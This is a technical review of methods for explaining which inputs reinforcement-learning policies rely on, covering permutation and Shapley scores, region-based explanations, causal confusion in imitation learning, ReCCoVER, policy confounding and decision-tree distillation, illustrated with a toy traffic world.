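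The average can also make two features look equal when their roles keep switching. For example, suppose the car goes only if the light is green and the road is clear, and all four combinations of light and road are equally common. Scrambling the light makes it red or green at even odds, and scrambling the road makes it clear or blocked at even odds.

| Light | Road | Scrambling the light | Scrambling the road | Size of the light's Shapley value | Size of the road's Shapley value |
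|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Clear | 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Green | Clear | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Red | Blocked | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Green | Blocked | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both methods give both features a score of 1/4. These equal scores don't show that only the light matters in one row and only the road in another.

A reckless car that goes if the light is green *or* the road is clear gets the same scores as the careful one, so a global ranking is the same for both. The light affects the reckless car's decision only when the road is blocked, and the road only when the light is red, so each feature again averages 1/4. But this car runs red lights when the road is clear, and hits the vehicle ahead when the light is green and the road is blocked.

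### Which states count, and how much

A global score depends on how often each kind of state occurs, as the earlier example of a longer red light showed, and so can the order of the features. If the car in the first table makes 60 more decisions at the red light, the light changes 32 of 160 decisions (20 per cent) and the vehicle still changes 20 (12.5 per cent). The light now ranks above the vehicle, although the car would act as before in every state.

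That calculation keeps the replacement colours half red and half green. A real shuffle draws them from the recorded states, so if most recorded lights are green, it will change the action at a red light more often than an even mix would.

An investigator who cares about accidents could weight each changed action by the points it loses instead of counting all changes equally. If running the red light gets the car −10 points when it would otherwise have earned about 10 more by the finish, the mistake loses about 20 points. Stopping for one step on a clear road loses only 1. Suppose the road is clear in all 40 decisions behind the other vehicle, so that scrambling the vehicle input only makes the car stop needlessly. The 2 mistakes from scrambling the light then lose about 40 points in total, while the 20 from scrambling the vehicle input lose 20, so the light ranks first.

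But if the vehicle ahead is blocking the way in half of those 40 decisions, about 10 of the 20 mistakes are crashes. Those crashes lose about 200 points, so the vehicle ranks first again. Weighting mistakes by the points they lose makes rare but dangerous decisions count for more, which makes the ranking more useful for safety work. But it still produces a single list, which can be in the wrong order at the red light.

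In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studies a policy that chooses doses for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He scores an input by cutting all its connections to the rest of the network and recalculating the patients' probability of survival. This removes the input at every step, so the score includes the effects of one bad dose on later ones, which scrambling the input for a single decision would miss.

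### What a single ranking is good for

A global ranking is useful because a list of six numbers is short enough to read and compare with an expert's expectations. It can also reveal unused features, because a feature that never affects the action scores zero under permutation, however the states are weighted.

A low score, or a zero from a small sample, is weak grounds for removing a feature that might matter in an emergency. Suppose a feature matters in one decision out of 1,000, and scrambling it changes that decision half the time. Shuffling its values once across 100 randomly chosen decisions will give it a score of zero about 95 per cent of the time.

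A single ranking works well when each input's relevance is stable across states. da Costa Cunha and colleagues gave a pole-balancing agent eight extra inputs that encoded the best action during training but were noise during testing. A global score showed that the agent relied on these inputs as well as the four real ones, and its average return fell from 416 in training conditions to 15 in the test. The extra inputs are unreliable in every state, so an engineer can tell that they should be removed without explaining each decision separately.

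Global scores can also show differences between agents if they are all tested on the same states. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compares agents using saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel or other input contributed to a network's output. The method adds up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball in a video game, and averages the totals over 50 fixed inputs. The resulting profile shows each object's share of the agent's "attention".

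In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN directed about 60 per cent of their attention at the bricks, while agents trained with A2C and PPO directed about 20 per cent there. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some points in training, but the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

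The recolouring makes this result convincing. The researchers acknowledge that a profile alone can't establish whether a policy uses the features highlighted in the profile. In the A2C and PPO agents, for example, the part of the network the researchers examined also feeds an estimate of future reward, so an object could receive attention because it helps predict the score, even if it doesn't help choose an action.

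The profiles give even less information about single states. An agent that divides its attention equally between ball and bricks at every moment has the same profile as one that attends only to the ball in half the inputs and only to the bricks in the rest. Every input in the test set must also contain all the objects under study. In the traffic world, that rule would exclude every state with no other vehicle in sight, including some where the action depends only on the light.

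The "trajectories" in the paper's title describe changes during training, not within an episode. In one task, a simulated arm learned to reach for a joystick and use it to park a toy car. Attention to proprioception, the arm's information about its own joints and muscles, rose early in training, while the agent was learning to reach. Attention to vision rose later, as the agent learned to park. A trained agent still has to reach before it can park, so the inputs it needs may well change in the same order within each episode. A profile averaged over a fixed set of inputs can't show whether they do, but separate profiles for reaching and parking could.

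### One explanation per region

Dividing the states into regions and explaining each region separately is a compromise between one ranking for the whole policy and one explanation per decision. The difficulty is finding regions in which the same features matter throughout.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, find the regions by repeated splitting. Their algorithm works on features with two values, 0 and 1:

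1. Sort the recorded states by the action the policy takes.
2. In each group, calculate how much each feature affects the expected return.
3. Take the group with the highest score and split it by the value of its most important feature.
4. Repeat until every score is at or below a chosen threshold.

The importance of feature $f$ in a group is the size of

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}.$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected returns of the group's states in which $f$ is 0 and 1, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group's states with those values. The algorithm then counts how often the policy moves from one group to another. The result is an abstract policy graph, in which each node is a group of states with its action and each arrow shows the probability of moving from one group to another.

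In the test task, a simple factory, the agent has to make a target item and needs some items to make others. In one example, the agent makes the target whenever it has items 2 and 3, and the graph represents all such states as one node. The other items don't matter in those states, which a reader can check against the factory's rules.

Topin and Veloso also tested factories with 15 items, which have 32,768 states. They built graphs from some of the states and checked whether the graphs identified the important features in each state. Graphs built from 10 per cent of the states were correct in more than 93 per cent of classifications, and those built from 80 per cent were correct in 98.7 per cent. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, even as the number of possible states rose from 32 to about a billion.

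Step 2 uses the expected return, so a split can reflect a difference in return that doesn't affect the current action. In another of Topin and Veloso's factories, the target needs items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up item 4. An agent without item 4 should make item 4 first, whether or not it has item 3. Each action gives a reward of −1 except the one that completes the target, so the return is −1 if the agent has item 3 and −3 if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally common, the importance of item 3 among states without item 4 is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the threshold they used. The algorithm therefore doesn't split the group, but with a slightly lower threshold it would, and it would mark item 3 as relevant to a choice that doesn't depend on it. The split would still be useful to someone who wants to know what the agent will do after making item 4.

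Step 1 can also leave a group with nothing to split, even when features matter there. In the go/wait rule, only a green light with a clear road leads to "go", so both features matter in that group but neither varies within it. A description of a group therefore has to include the values all its states share, as well as the splits that produced it.

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, group states by the features the policy needs. They train a network to sort states into clusters and to give each cluster a mask with a weight $g$ between 0 and 1 for every feature. The masked version of a state $s$ is

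$$\hat s = g \odot s + (1-g) \odot s_{\text{baseline}},$$

where $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication and $s_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference state, here the start of an episode. A feature with weight 1 keeps its current value, and one with weight 0 goes back to its starting value. Training rewards masks that leave the policy's action probabilities nearly unchanged while keeping the weights small. It also pushes each state to belong clearly to one cluster. The policy itself stays fixed.

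In the game Flappy Bird, a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and the policy observes 12 features. Before the first pipe appears, the policy relies mainly on the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation. In the cluster where the bird flaps to pass the first pipe, the policy relies on that pipe's position, especially its lower edge, and to some extent on the second pipe. Rotation still matters, but vertical speed doesn't. A single importance ranking for the whole game would merge these two situations.

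The masks preserved the policy's performance. Its average return in Flappy Bird was 480 with the original inputs and 492 with masked ones, a difference well within the variation between episodes. When the researchers turned Shapley values into masks with the same formula, the return fell to about 10. That comparison favours their method, because they trained it for this purpose and Shapley values are meant for a different one. They also didn't test a single mask for the whole policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success comes from having separate clusters.

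A weight of 0 means that the policy would act the same if the feature went back to its starting value, but some other value might still change the action. If an episode in the traffic world starts with a green light and a clear road, both features could have a weight of 0 at every later green light with a clear road, because the car goes just as it did at the start. Turning the light red or blocking the road would still stop it. Bekkemoen and Langseth report a cluster like this in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Both of the policy's inputs have a weight of 0 in that cluster because the policy acts as it does in the start state.

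Choosing the number of clusters also takes judgement. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose 5 for Mountain Car and 11 for Flappy Bird by inspecting the results of several runs. Too few clusters bring back the problem of averaging, and too many leave the reader with a long list of explanations.

Regions built from actions or features can be hard to picture because their states may be scattered across the task. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by how the policy moves between them. In a grid with four rooms, their regions match the rooms, and the doors stand out as intermediate goals. Grouping the same states by action produces scattered patches. But a region that is easy to picture doesn't necessarily have one set of relevant features. The cells around a traffic light would probably form one region containing both red and green states.

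### Following relevance through whole runs

Permutation importance can be computed for a single state instead of averaged over many. An investigator replaces one feature's value in that state with values from other states and measures how the policy's choice changes. Repeating this for each feature ranks the features for that state alone. Gross labels every state with its top-ranked feature and then calculates how likely a run is to pass through states with a given label. He does this with COOL-MC, a tool that combines such labels with probabilistic model checking, a way to calculate exact probabilities for sequences of events.

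His case study uses a public benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The benchmark groups patients' conditions into 716 states, each described by 47 features, and adds an artificial starting state. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. COOL-MC follows the trained policy from the start and records every state the policy can reach and the probability of each transition. The policy's survival probability is 87.51 per cent, the highest any policy can achieve in this model.

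The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours ranks first in 93.4 per cent of states, and removing that input lowers survival more than removing any other. Gross concludes that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a weakness that is not visible in its perfect survival score. He warns that the policy could fail where the relationship between past doses and the patient's condition differs from that in the data.

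The warning is reasonable, but the ranking doesn't show that the policy relies on almost nothing else. A feature ranks first whether it scores far above the other 46 or only slightly above the next one. Shuffling past doses also creates combinations that none of the 716 states contains, so some actions may have changed in response to patients who couldn't exist in the model.

Gross also reports that, with probability 1, a patient's run reaches a state where the past dose ranks first. This result adds little, because a run needs to reach only one such state. If every trip in the traffic world includes a stretch behind the other vehicle and a stop at a red light with a clear road, the probability of reaching a state where the vehicle ranks first is 1, and so is the probability for the light. The probability that the past dose ranks first at every step until the outcome would be more informative.

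The same kind of calculation can already answer similar questions about treatment. For example, 21.6 per cent of patients survive without the policy ever giving them fluid or the drug. Combining such questions with the feature labels could show whether the policy uses different information for patients whose blood pressure is falling. The past dose doesn't rank first in the remaining 6.6 per cent of states, about 47 of the 717. Gross doesn't report which features rank first in those states or how many patients pass through them.

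## How can a policy rely on the wrong input in only some states?

A policy can perform perfectly while using the wrong input, as long as that input keeps matching the right one. Gross's sepsis policy, for example, had the highest possible survival probability in its model, although it mostly continued or adjusted the last dose. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a feature that merely accompanies the correct reason for an action, so the policy fails when the two no longer occur together. This failure may occur in only a few states, in which case hiding the feature everywhere could worsen decisions that need it.

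### The brake light on the dashboard

The simplest way to copy an expert, behavioural cloning, is to record what the expert observed and did, and train a network to predict the action from the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that agents that learn by copying an expert can perform worse when given more information, and attributes this to reliance on the wrong input.

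"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model A can predict braking from that light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so model A has no cue to brake for a pedestrian. Model B has to learn from the view ahead, and it drives well.

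Testing model A on more recordings of the expert wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the light matches the braking in those too. The two stop matching only when the network's own actions determine what it observes next.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues as evidence from a realistic setting. Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path.

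| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the recent path predicted the expert's actions better, as its lower perplexity shows, but drove only about half as far. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the distances are the stronger evidence. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because it would normally worsen predictions on unseen recordings, and here they improved. The figures don't show which part of the path caused the worse driving.

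For a more controlled test, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the agent's observations in five simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, they printed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. The network that received the number was better than a network without it at predicting expert actions that were not in the training data, but it scored lower when it played the game.

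### Searching for the right mask

Their remedy starts by training one network under random masks. For an observation $x$ and a mask $G$, the policy is

$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\; G).$$

As in the traffic world, the network $f$ receives both the masked observation and the mask. Training draws a new mask at random each time, so with $n$ features a single network learns a policy for each of the $2^n$ masks. A search then looks for the best one:

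1. Draw a mask, favouring features that have gone with high returns so far.
2. Run the policy for that mask for one episode and record the return.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the return by adding up one weight for each visible feature.
4. After enough episodes, keep the features with positive weights and hide the rest.

The linear model makes the search fast because it requires estimating only $n$ weights instead of testing every mask separately. If an expert is available, the search can instead query the expert for its action in the states where the masked policies disagree most.

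On Mountain Car and a simulated hopping robot, which both have few inputs, running the policies identified the correct mask within tens of episodes. GAIL, another method, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot. For three Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then removed the harm caused by the added number in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert didn't work on these games.

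Statistics from the recordings could not have replaced the search. In Mountain Car, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each feature adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading feature added 0.027. All three values are close to zero because the earlier state and action already determine almost everything the expert observes next. A standard test for causes would therefore have rejected the true causes along with the misleading feature.

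The method also needs causes and distractions to be in separate features. When the researchers mixed the three Mountain Car inputs, so that each new input contained a bit of all three, no mask could hide the previous action without also hiding part of the other two. The return after the search was −145 instead of −137, and with expert queries it was −165 instead of −140.

### One mask for every state

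The search assumes that the same features cause the expert's actions at every step. That was true in these tests, since no decision needed the previous action. Gajcin and Dusparic object that a feature can be useful in one state and misleading in another. Their example is a system that decides which patients need urgent care. Arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, so the system may learn to recommend emergency care for anyone with arm pain, including a patient with a minor arm injury. The system should disregard arm pain when a patient has a heart attack but treat it as an important factor when choosing treatment for an arm injury, which a single mask can't do because it keeps or removes the feature for every patient.

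Let $N(s)$ be the features that a good decision needs in state $s$. A fixed mask $G$ that never lacks a needed feature must include every feature that any state needs:

$$G \supseteq \bigcup_s N(s).$$

In each state, the policy then also receives all the features in $G$ that are outside $N(s)$ and may rely on them. In the traffic world, a mask that shows the vehicle ahead when the light is green also shows it when the light is red.

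Choosing the mask by its return doesn't solve this. If the vehicle ahead runs the red light on one trip in ten, and a car that copies it loses about 20 points each time, copying lowers the average return by about 2 points per trip. If hiding the vehicle would cause a crash on one trip in four, and each crash also loses about 20 points, hiding it lowers the average return by about 5. The search would therefore keep the vehicle visible, and the car would still run red lights behind it.

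### Ignoring an input that is visible

A mask limits which inputs a policy can use, but the policy doesn't have to use every input it receives. A network that observes both the light and the vehicle ahead can learn to wait whenever the light is red and to check the vehicle only when the light is green. So even with a fixed mask, a policy can rely on different inputs in different states. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training.

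The next table compares three rules that the network might learn for a car at the light, right behind the other vehicle.

| Light | Vehicle ahead | Right action | Copy the vehicle | Follow the light alone | Check both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Moves | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Green | Stands still | Wait | Wait | Go, and crash | Wait |
| Red | Stands still | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Red | Moves | Wait | Go, and run the light | Wait | Wait |

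If the other vehicle always obeys the light in training, the fourth row never occurs there. Copying the vehicle is then always right and uses only one input, while following the light alone leads to crashes. Checking both inputs earns no more reward than copying, so the network may well learn to copy.

Training therefore has to include enough red lights at which the vehicle ahead moves, and it has to penalise the car for following. If the vehicle ahead runs one red light in a hundred and the penalty for following it is 20 points, copying loses an average of only 0.2 points per red light. That is less than the penalty for waiting one extra step, and a learning algorithm could easily fail to detect it among the random variation in returns.

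A mask that changed with the state could hide the vehicle at every red light, so the policy could not copy it there. But if a second network were trained on the same orderly traffic to decide when to hide features, hiding the vehicle at a red light would never increase the reward, so training would not favor it.

More varied training can't help if the imitator doesn't observe the input that the expert's decision was based on. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes methods that make imitation more robust by reweighting states or covering more of them. None of these methods changes the relationship between the expert's action and what the imitator observes. If the expert could see the traffic light but the imitator's camera doesn't capture it, the vehicle ahead remains the best available clue, however many states the training covers.

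### How ReCCoVER tests a policy

Gajcin and Dusparic designed ReCCoVER, a five-step method, to find such faults before a policy is deployed and to suggest different features for the part of the task where a fault does damage.

**Find the critical states.** Testing every state would take too long, so the method selects those from which every possible next state is worth less. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, a state is critical when

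$$V_\pi(s) > V_\pi(s') \quad \text{for every state } s' \text{ that one action can lead to.}$$

These are usually states just before a large reward. For example, if a green light is five steps from the goal, the road is clear and $\gamma = 1$, a good policy's expected return is 14 one cell before the light, 15 at the light and 6 just after it. It then rises to 9 one step from the goal and falls to 0 at the goal. The expected return peaks at the light and next to the goal because it excludes rewards the car has already collected. Taken literally, the definition excludes any state in which some action changes nothing, since no state is worth more than itself. Such actions presumably don't count.

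This step trains a policy for each set of features by adapting the random masks of de Haan and colleagues to reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, the method draws a set of features and hides the others until the episode ends. It then updates the network only on stored experience from episodes with the same set.

The method creates unfamiliar situations by changing one feature of a critical state and keeping the new state only if it is rare in the policy's recorded experience. The novelty of a state that occurs $n$ times in the record is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if it never occurs. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9. A state that occurs twice has a novelty of 0.71, so they kept only states that appeared in the record at most once.

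The method lets the original policy and the policies for the different feature sets each act in the altered situation for a few steps, then compares their returns. If the original's return is much lower than one of the others, the method flags the critical state. The comparison is necessary because an intervention can make a task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. All the policies then fail, so the method doesn't flag the state.

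To propose other features, a person examines the flagged situations, decides which part of the task they belong to, and assigns that part the features of the policy that did best.

### The taxi and the traffic light

For the first test, Gajcin and Dusparic used the taxi task with the added passenger description, which predicted the destination well but not perfectly. They deliberately trained a confused policy by replacing the destination with random values, which forced the policy to use the description. Then they trained policies for four sets of features: all features, all but the description, all but the destination, and all but those two. The last set is enough to fetch a passenger but not to deliver one.

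ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, in which the taxi was about to pick up or drop off the passenger. It flagged four of them, one for each destination, and all four were drop-offs. When the researchers changed the destination in those states, the confused policy did badly and the policy that ignored the description did well.

Flags are missing at pick-up partly because each policy acted for only three steps in the test, and a taxi that has just picked up a passenger usually needs longer to reach the destination. The confused policy would still deliver the passenger to the wrong place later, but the test shows only where the mistake affects the outcome within three steps.

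In the traffic world, the confused policy was the copying car, trained with random values for the light's colour. The three feature sets were all the features, all but the light's colour, and all but the other vehicle's action. Each policy acted for a single step. ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the light and one next to the goal, where the light doesn't affect the action. It flagged only the one at the light, where the confused policy followed a vehicle through red while the policy without the other vehicle's action as an input stopped.

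The researchers then trained a repaired policy. When the car was at a red light, the policy received the actual colour and random values for the other vehicle's action. Everywhere else, it received the other vehicle's actual action and random values for the colour. The next table compares the results.

| Result | Taxi, confused | Traffic, confused | Traffic, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | 16 | 2 | 1 |
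| Altered situations per critical state, on average | 8.81 | 14 | 15 |
| Critical states with confusion | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The zero for the repaired traffic policy may not show that the repair worked, because ReCCoVER examined that policy in only one critical state, and Gajcin and Dusparic don't say which. If it was the state next to the goal, ReCCoVER never tested the repair at the red light.

It is also hard to tell what fixed the repaired policy, because the researchers changed its training in two ways. They used random values, and they let the vehicle ahead run red lights. Both changes teach the car to wait at red even if the other vehicle appears to move. A policy that received every feature might have learned this from the rule-breaking vehicle alone. The experiment didn't include such a policy, so it can't show that changing the visible features with the state made any difference.

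This traffic world may not need more than one set of features. Gajcin and Dusparic write that each of their three sets is enough to learn the whole task if the other vehicle obeys the rules, but they later write that a policy without the other vehicle's action can't handle the whole task because it needs the action to avoid collisions. The first statement seems closer to the truth. A car that knows where the other vehicle is could move only into cells that are already empty. It would start a step or so later than a car that also knows what the vehicle is doing, and lose about a point each time. One fixed set without the vehicle's action would then be nearly as good as a set that changes. This isn't true of the medical example, because some treatment decisions there depend on the arm pain itself.

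### What the method could miss

Since the researchers created both faults themselves, the experiments show that ReCCoVER can find a known fault in a small task, but not how often it finds an unknown one. Knowing which feature was misleading also made the search easy, because they had to train far fewer policies. The taxi's five features allow 32 sets and the traffic world's six allow 64, but the researchers tried only four and three, including one in each task without the misleading feature.

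Looking only at critical states leaves out some dangerous ones. For example, a mistake while following another vehicle on an open road could cause a crash, but the method wouldn't select that state because the car is not about to earn a large reward. Changing one feature at a time can also miss faults that appear only when two features change together.

ReCCoVER can also raise false alarms. The original policy might fail in an altered situation only because it wasn't trained on it, and another policy might succeed because its training happened to include something similar. ReCCoVER has no fixed rule for how large the gap in returns must be, but the decision was easy in these tasks because a mistake brings a clear penalty. Gajcin and Dusparic call the work exploratory and list the number of feature sets and the manual steps as the main obstacles to wider use.

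### Habits that a policy creates for itself

Agents can also learn to rely on the wrong input when nobody tampers with their training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a maze in which the agent must walk to the goal whose colour matches a green or purple signal. The agent sees the signal only at the start but can remember it. It earns 1 point at the right goal, loses 1 at the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step.

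At first the agent has to remember the signal all the way. Once it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can tell from its location which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal after the first move and still reach the right goal every time, though it needs the signal to choose that first move.

Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO often went to the wrong goal because they chose it based on their new location. The ice only forced the agents into positions they could also have reached in the original maze.

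The researchers call this policy confounding, because the policy itself creates the misleading correlation. In the traffic world, the other driver links the vehicle's action to the light. In the maze, the agent's own habit links its location to the signal. Formally, let $\Phi(s)$ be the features that the policy keeps from state $s$. The policy $\pi$ confounds this selection if, for some state and action,

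$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in predicting the next state. The left side is the reward when the policy has brought about these feature values itself. The right side is the reward when an outside intervention sets them and the hidden features can be anything. An agent that walks to the green goal by habit earns 1 point. An agent that someone places there could earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

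A policy can stop using an input in most states and keep using it in one because neural networks tend to drop inputs that no longer help, and which inputs help depends on the states the policy still visits. PPO is especially prone to this because it learns only from its current policy's experience. In the tests, PPO's return in the altered maze first rose and then fell as the agent settled into its preferred paths.

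The experiments also give some idea of how varied training needs to be. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which includes paths the agent no longer takes. It kept doing well in the altered maze when it stored the last 100,000 steps, but its performance fell when it stored only the last 10,000. It recovered when 10 per cent of its actions stayed random throughout training. For PPO, replacing 20 per cent of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze, but random noise wasn't enough in a second task, where the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete answer, and that random exploration can be unsafe outside a simulator.

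### Training that weakens the habit

A change to the training itself can also help. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, compares two ways of updating a policy. One uses $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The other uses the advantage, which subtracts the average return over the states that look the same to the policy:

$$A(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(\Phi(s)).$$

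In a version of the key task, the agent observes its location and whether it has the key. It receives 1 point for opening the door with the key and nothing for opening it without the key. During training, the agent always starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches the cell next to the door. Suppose a policy picks the best action 90 per cent of the time but uses only the location. The table shows the size of the update for stepping to the door from the cell next to it.

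| Situation next to the door | Update with expected return | Update with advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the key | 1 | 0.006 |
| The agent doesn't have the key | 0 | −0.994 |

When training uses the expected return, every successful trip strengthens the policy's tendency to go to the door from that cell, and the rare trip without the key does nothing to weaken it. When training uses the advantage, successful trips hardly change the policy any more, but a trip without the key changes it a great deal, so the policy is more likely to keep using the key.

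For each state in the coloured maze, Suau switched the signal in the agent's observations to the other colour and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 100,000 training steps, the agent trained on expected returns largely ignored the signal except at the start, while the agent trained on advantages used it throughout the maze.

The remedy doesn't require anyone to choose a mask or mark out regions. But many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of experience, which removes the effect. Suau suggests this is why PPO failed in the earlier study. His tests used three small tasks built to expose the problem, and he doesn't claim that advantages are guaranteed to lead a policy to the true causes.

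### Repairs that use one mask

Much of the other recent work on automatically repairing imitation policies still looks for one set of inputs for the whole task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied de Haan's search to a simulated two-armed robot that had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test.

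The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot completed the transfer without the extra cubes. ACT is the standard imitation method that Chen and colleagues started from.

| Method | Completed transfers |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained with varied numbers of extra cubes | 34–91% |
| Random-mask network, best mask found | 82% |
| Random-mask network, random mask | 48% |
| Random-mask network, everything visible | 2% |

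ACT completed 89 per cent of transfers with the extra cubes still on the table, so removing those six irrelevant objects eliminated most of its success. The mask search restored most of the lost performance. Part of the gain came from training under random masks, since even a random mask did twice as well as ACT. With everything visible, the network succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that irrelevant information is so harmful, because a random mask hides about half of the roughly 150,000 image features, and the network had practically never received all of them at once.

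Training on varied scenes reached 91 per cent, slightly better than the mask, when those scenes were close enough to the test, but it required more demonstrations. The mask stayed the same for the whole episode, and Chen and colleagues restricted their causal analysis to a single time step. A fixed mask suits cubes that are irrelevant throughout, but it wouldn't help with an object that the robot needs while lifting the cube and should ignore while passing it on.

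Another method assumes that causal relationships stay the same over time. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with experts who respond to something the imitator can't observe directly, and it pools the data from all time steps to estimate one policy. Pooling provides more data for each estimate, but it wouldn't suit a task in which the causes of the expert's actions change between stages.

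*TransMASK* (2026) removes the separate search by learning a sparse mask during ordinary imitation training, using the same error signal as the policy. But that signal can't distinguish a cause from a clue that always accompanies it. The paper acknowledges that irrelevant features may correlate with the expert's actions by accident, especially in small datasets, and that the mask may then keep them.

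### A mask from the expert's eyes

Human gaze can serve as a mask that changes at every moment. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. For each image, *GABRIL* makes a map that is bright around the point where the person was looking. The map also includes gaze points from slightly earlier and later images, at lower brightness, because people remember what they have just seen and often look ahead to what they will need next.

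During training, the network has to predict the expert's action and also match its own internal activity to the map. If $L_{\text{action}}$ is the error in the predicted action and $L_{\text{gaze}}$ is the mismatch with the map, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{gaze}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the gaze counts. The trained policy doesn't need gaze data. In one driving example, the network's activity centred on the relevant parts of the scene while the car waited at a traffic light to turn left. Moments later, it included an approaching bicycle to which the car had to give way.

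In Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the method scored on average 27.1 per cent more than plain behavioural cloning, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best earlier method tested. The gain varied widely between games, with practically none in Road Runner and UpNDown. In the driving simulator, the method improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on new ones. In two Atari games, it still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the demonstrations, which matters because eye tracking is expensive.

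The gaze map changes with each image, but the theory behind the method divides features into causes and distractions once for the whole task. It requires that changing a distraction never change the action. The vehicle ahead counts as a cause because some decisions need it, so the policy isn't required to ignore it at a red light. The Atari tests also don't cover inputs that matter in only some states, because the printed action is useless in every image and one fixed mask could remove it.

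Where experts look also doesn't always show why they act. A driver waiting at a red light may well look at the car in front, and the map would then highlight the input that the policy should ignore. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that distractions can attract even an expert's eyes. They add that their method isn't designed for policies that copy the expert's earlier actions from one moment to the next, an error that a network given the car's recent path can make.

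## Can an agent be built to show which inputs it uses in each state?

Gaze maps guide training, but the trained network still receives the whole image and can respond to any part of it. In other designs, the policy itself selects features, so each decision leaves a record of the features involved. The record is reliable only if the features it leaves out could not have changed the action. Decision trees and agents penalized for each observation can meet this condition because they choose each feature before reading its value. Attention networks read every feature before assigning it a weight, so their records are less reliable because a feature with little weight could still have changed the action.

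### The path through a decision tree

In a decision-tree policy, each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. The explanation of a decision is the list of tests on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. Different states can follow different paths, so the features in the explanation can change from step to step.

The features on a path always form a sufficient set. As long as they keep their values, every test on the path has the same result, and the tree chooses the same action whatever the other features are. But the set may not be minimal. The car's tree tests the light first, so every path includes the light, even when a blocked road alone determines the action. Letting one feature vary at a time, and dropping it if the action stays the same, removes the unnecessary ones.

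Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, which suit the numerical weights of a network better than the yes-or-no tests of a tree. Researchers therefore often train a network first and then distil it, which means training a tree to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a well-known method called VIPER:

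1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and look up the network's action in every state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because the tree's mistakes can lead to states the network never visits. Qian and colleagues fitted their trees only to runs of the original agents. This may be one reason their Lunar Lander trees earned less reward than the agents.

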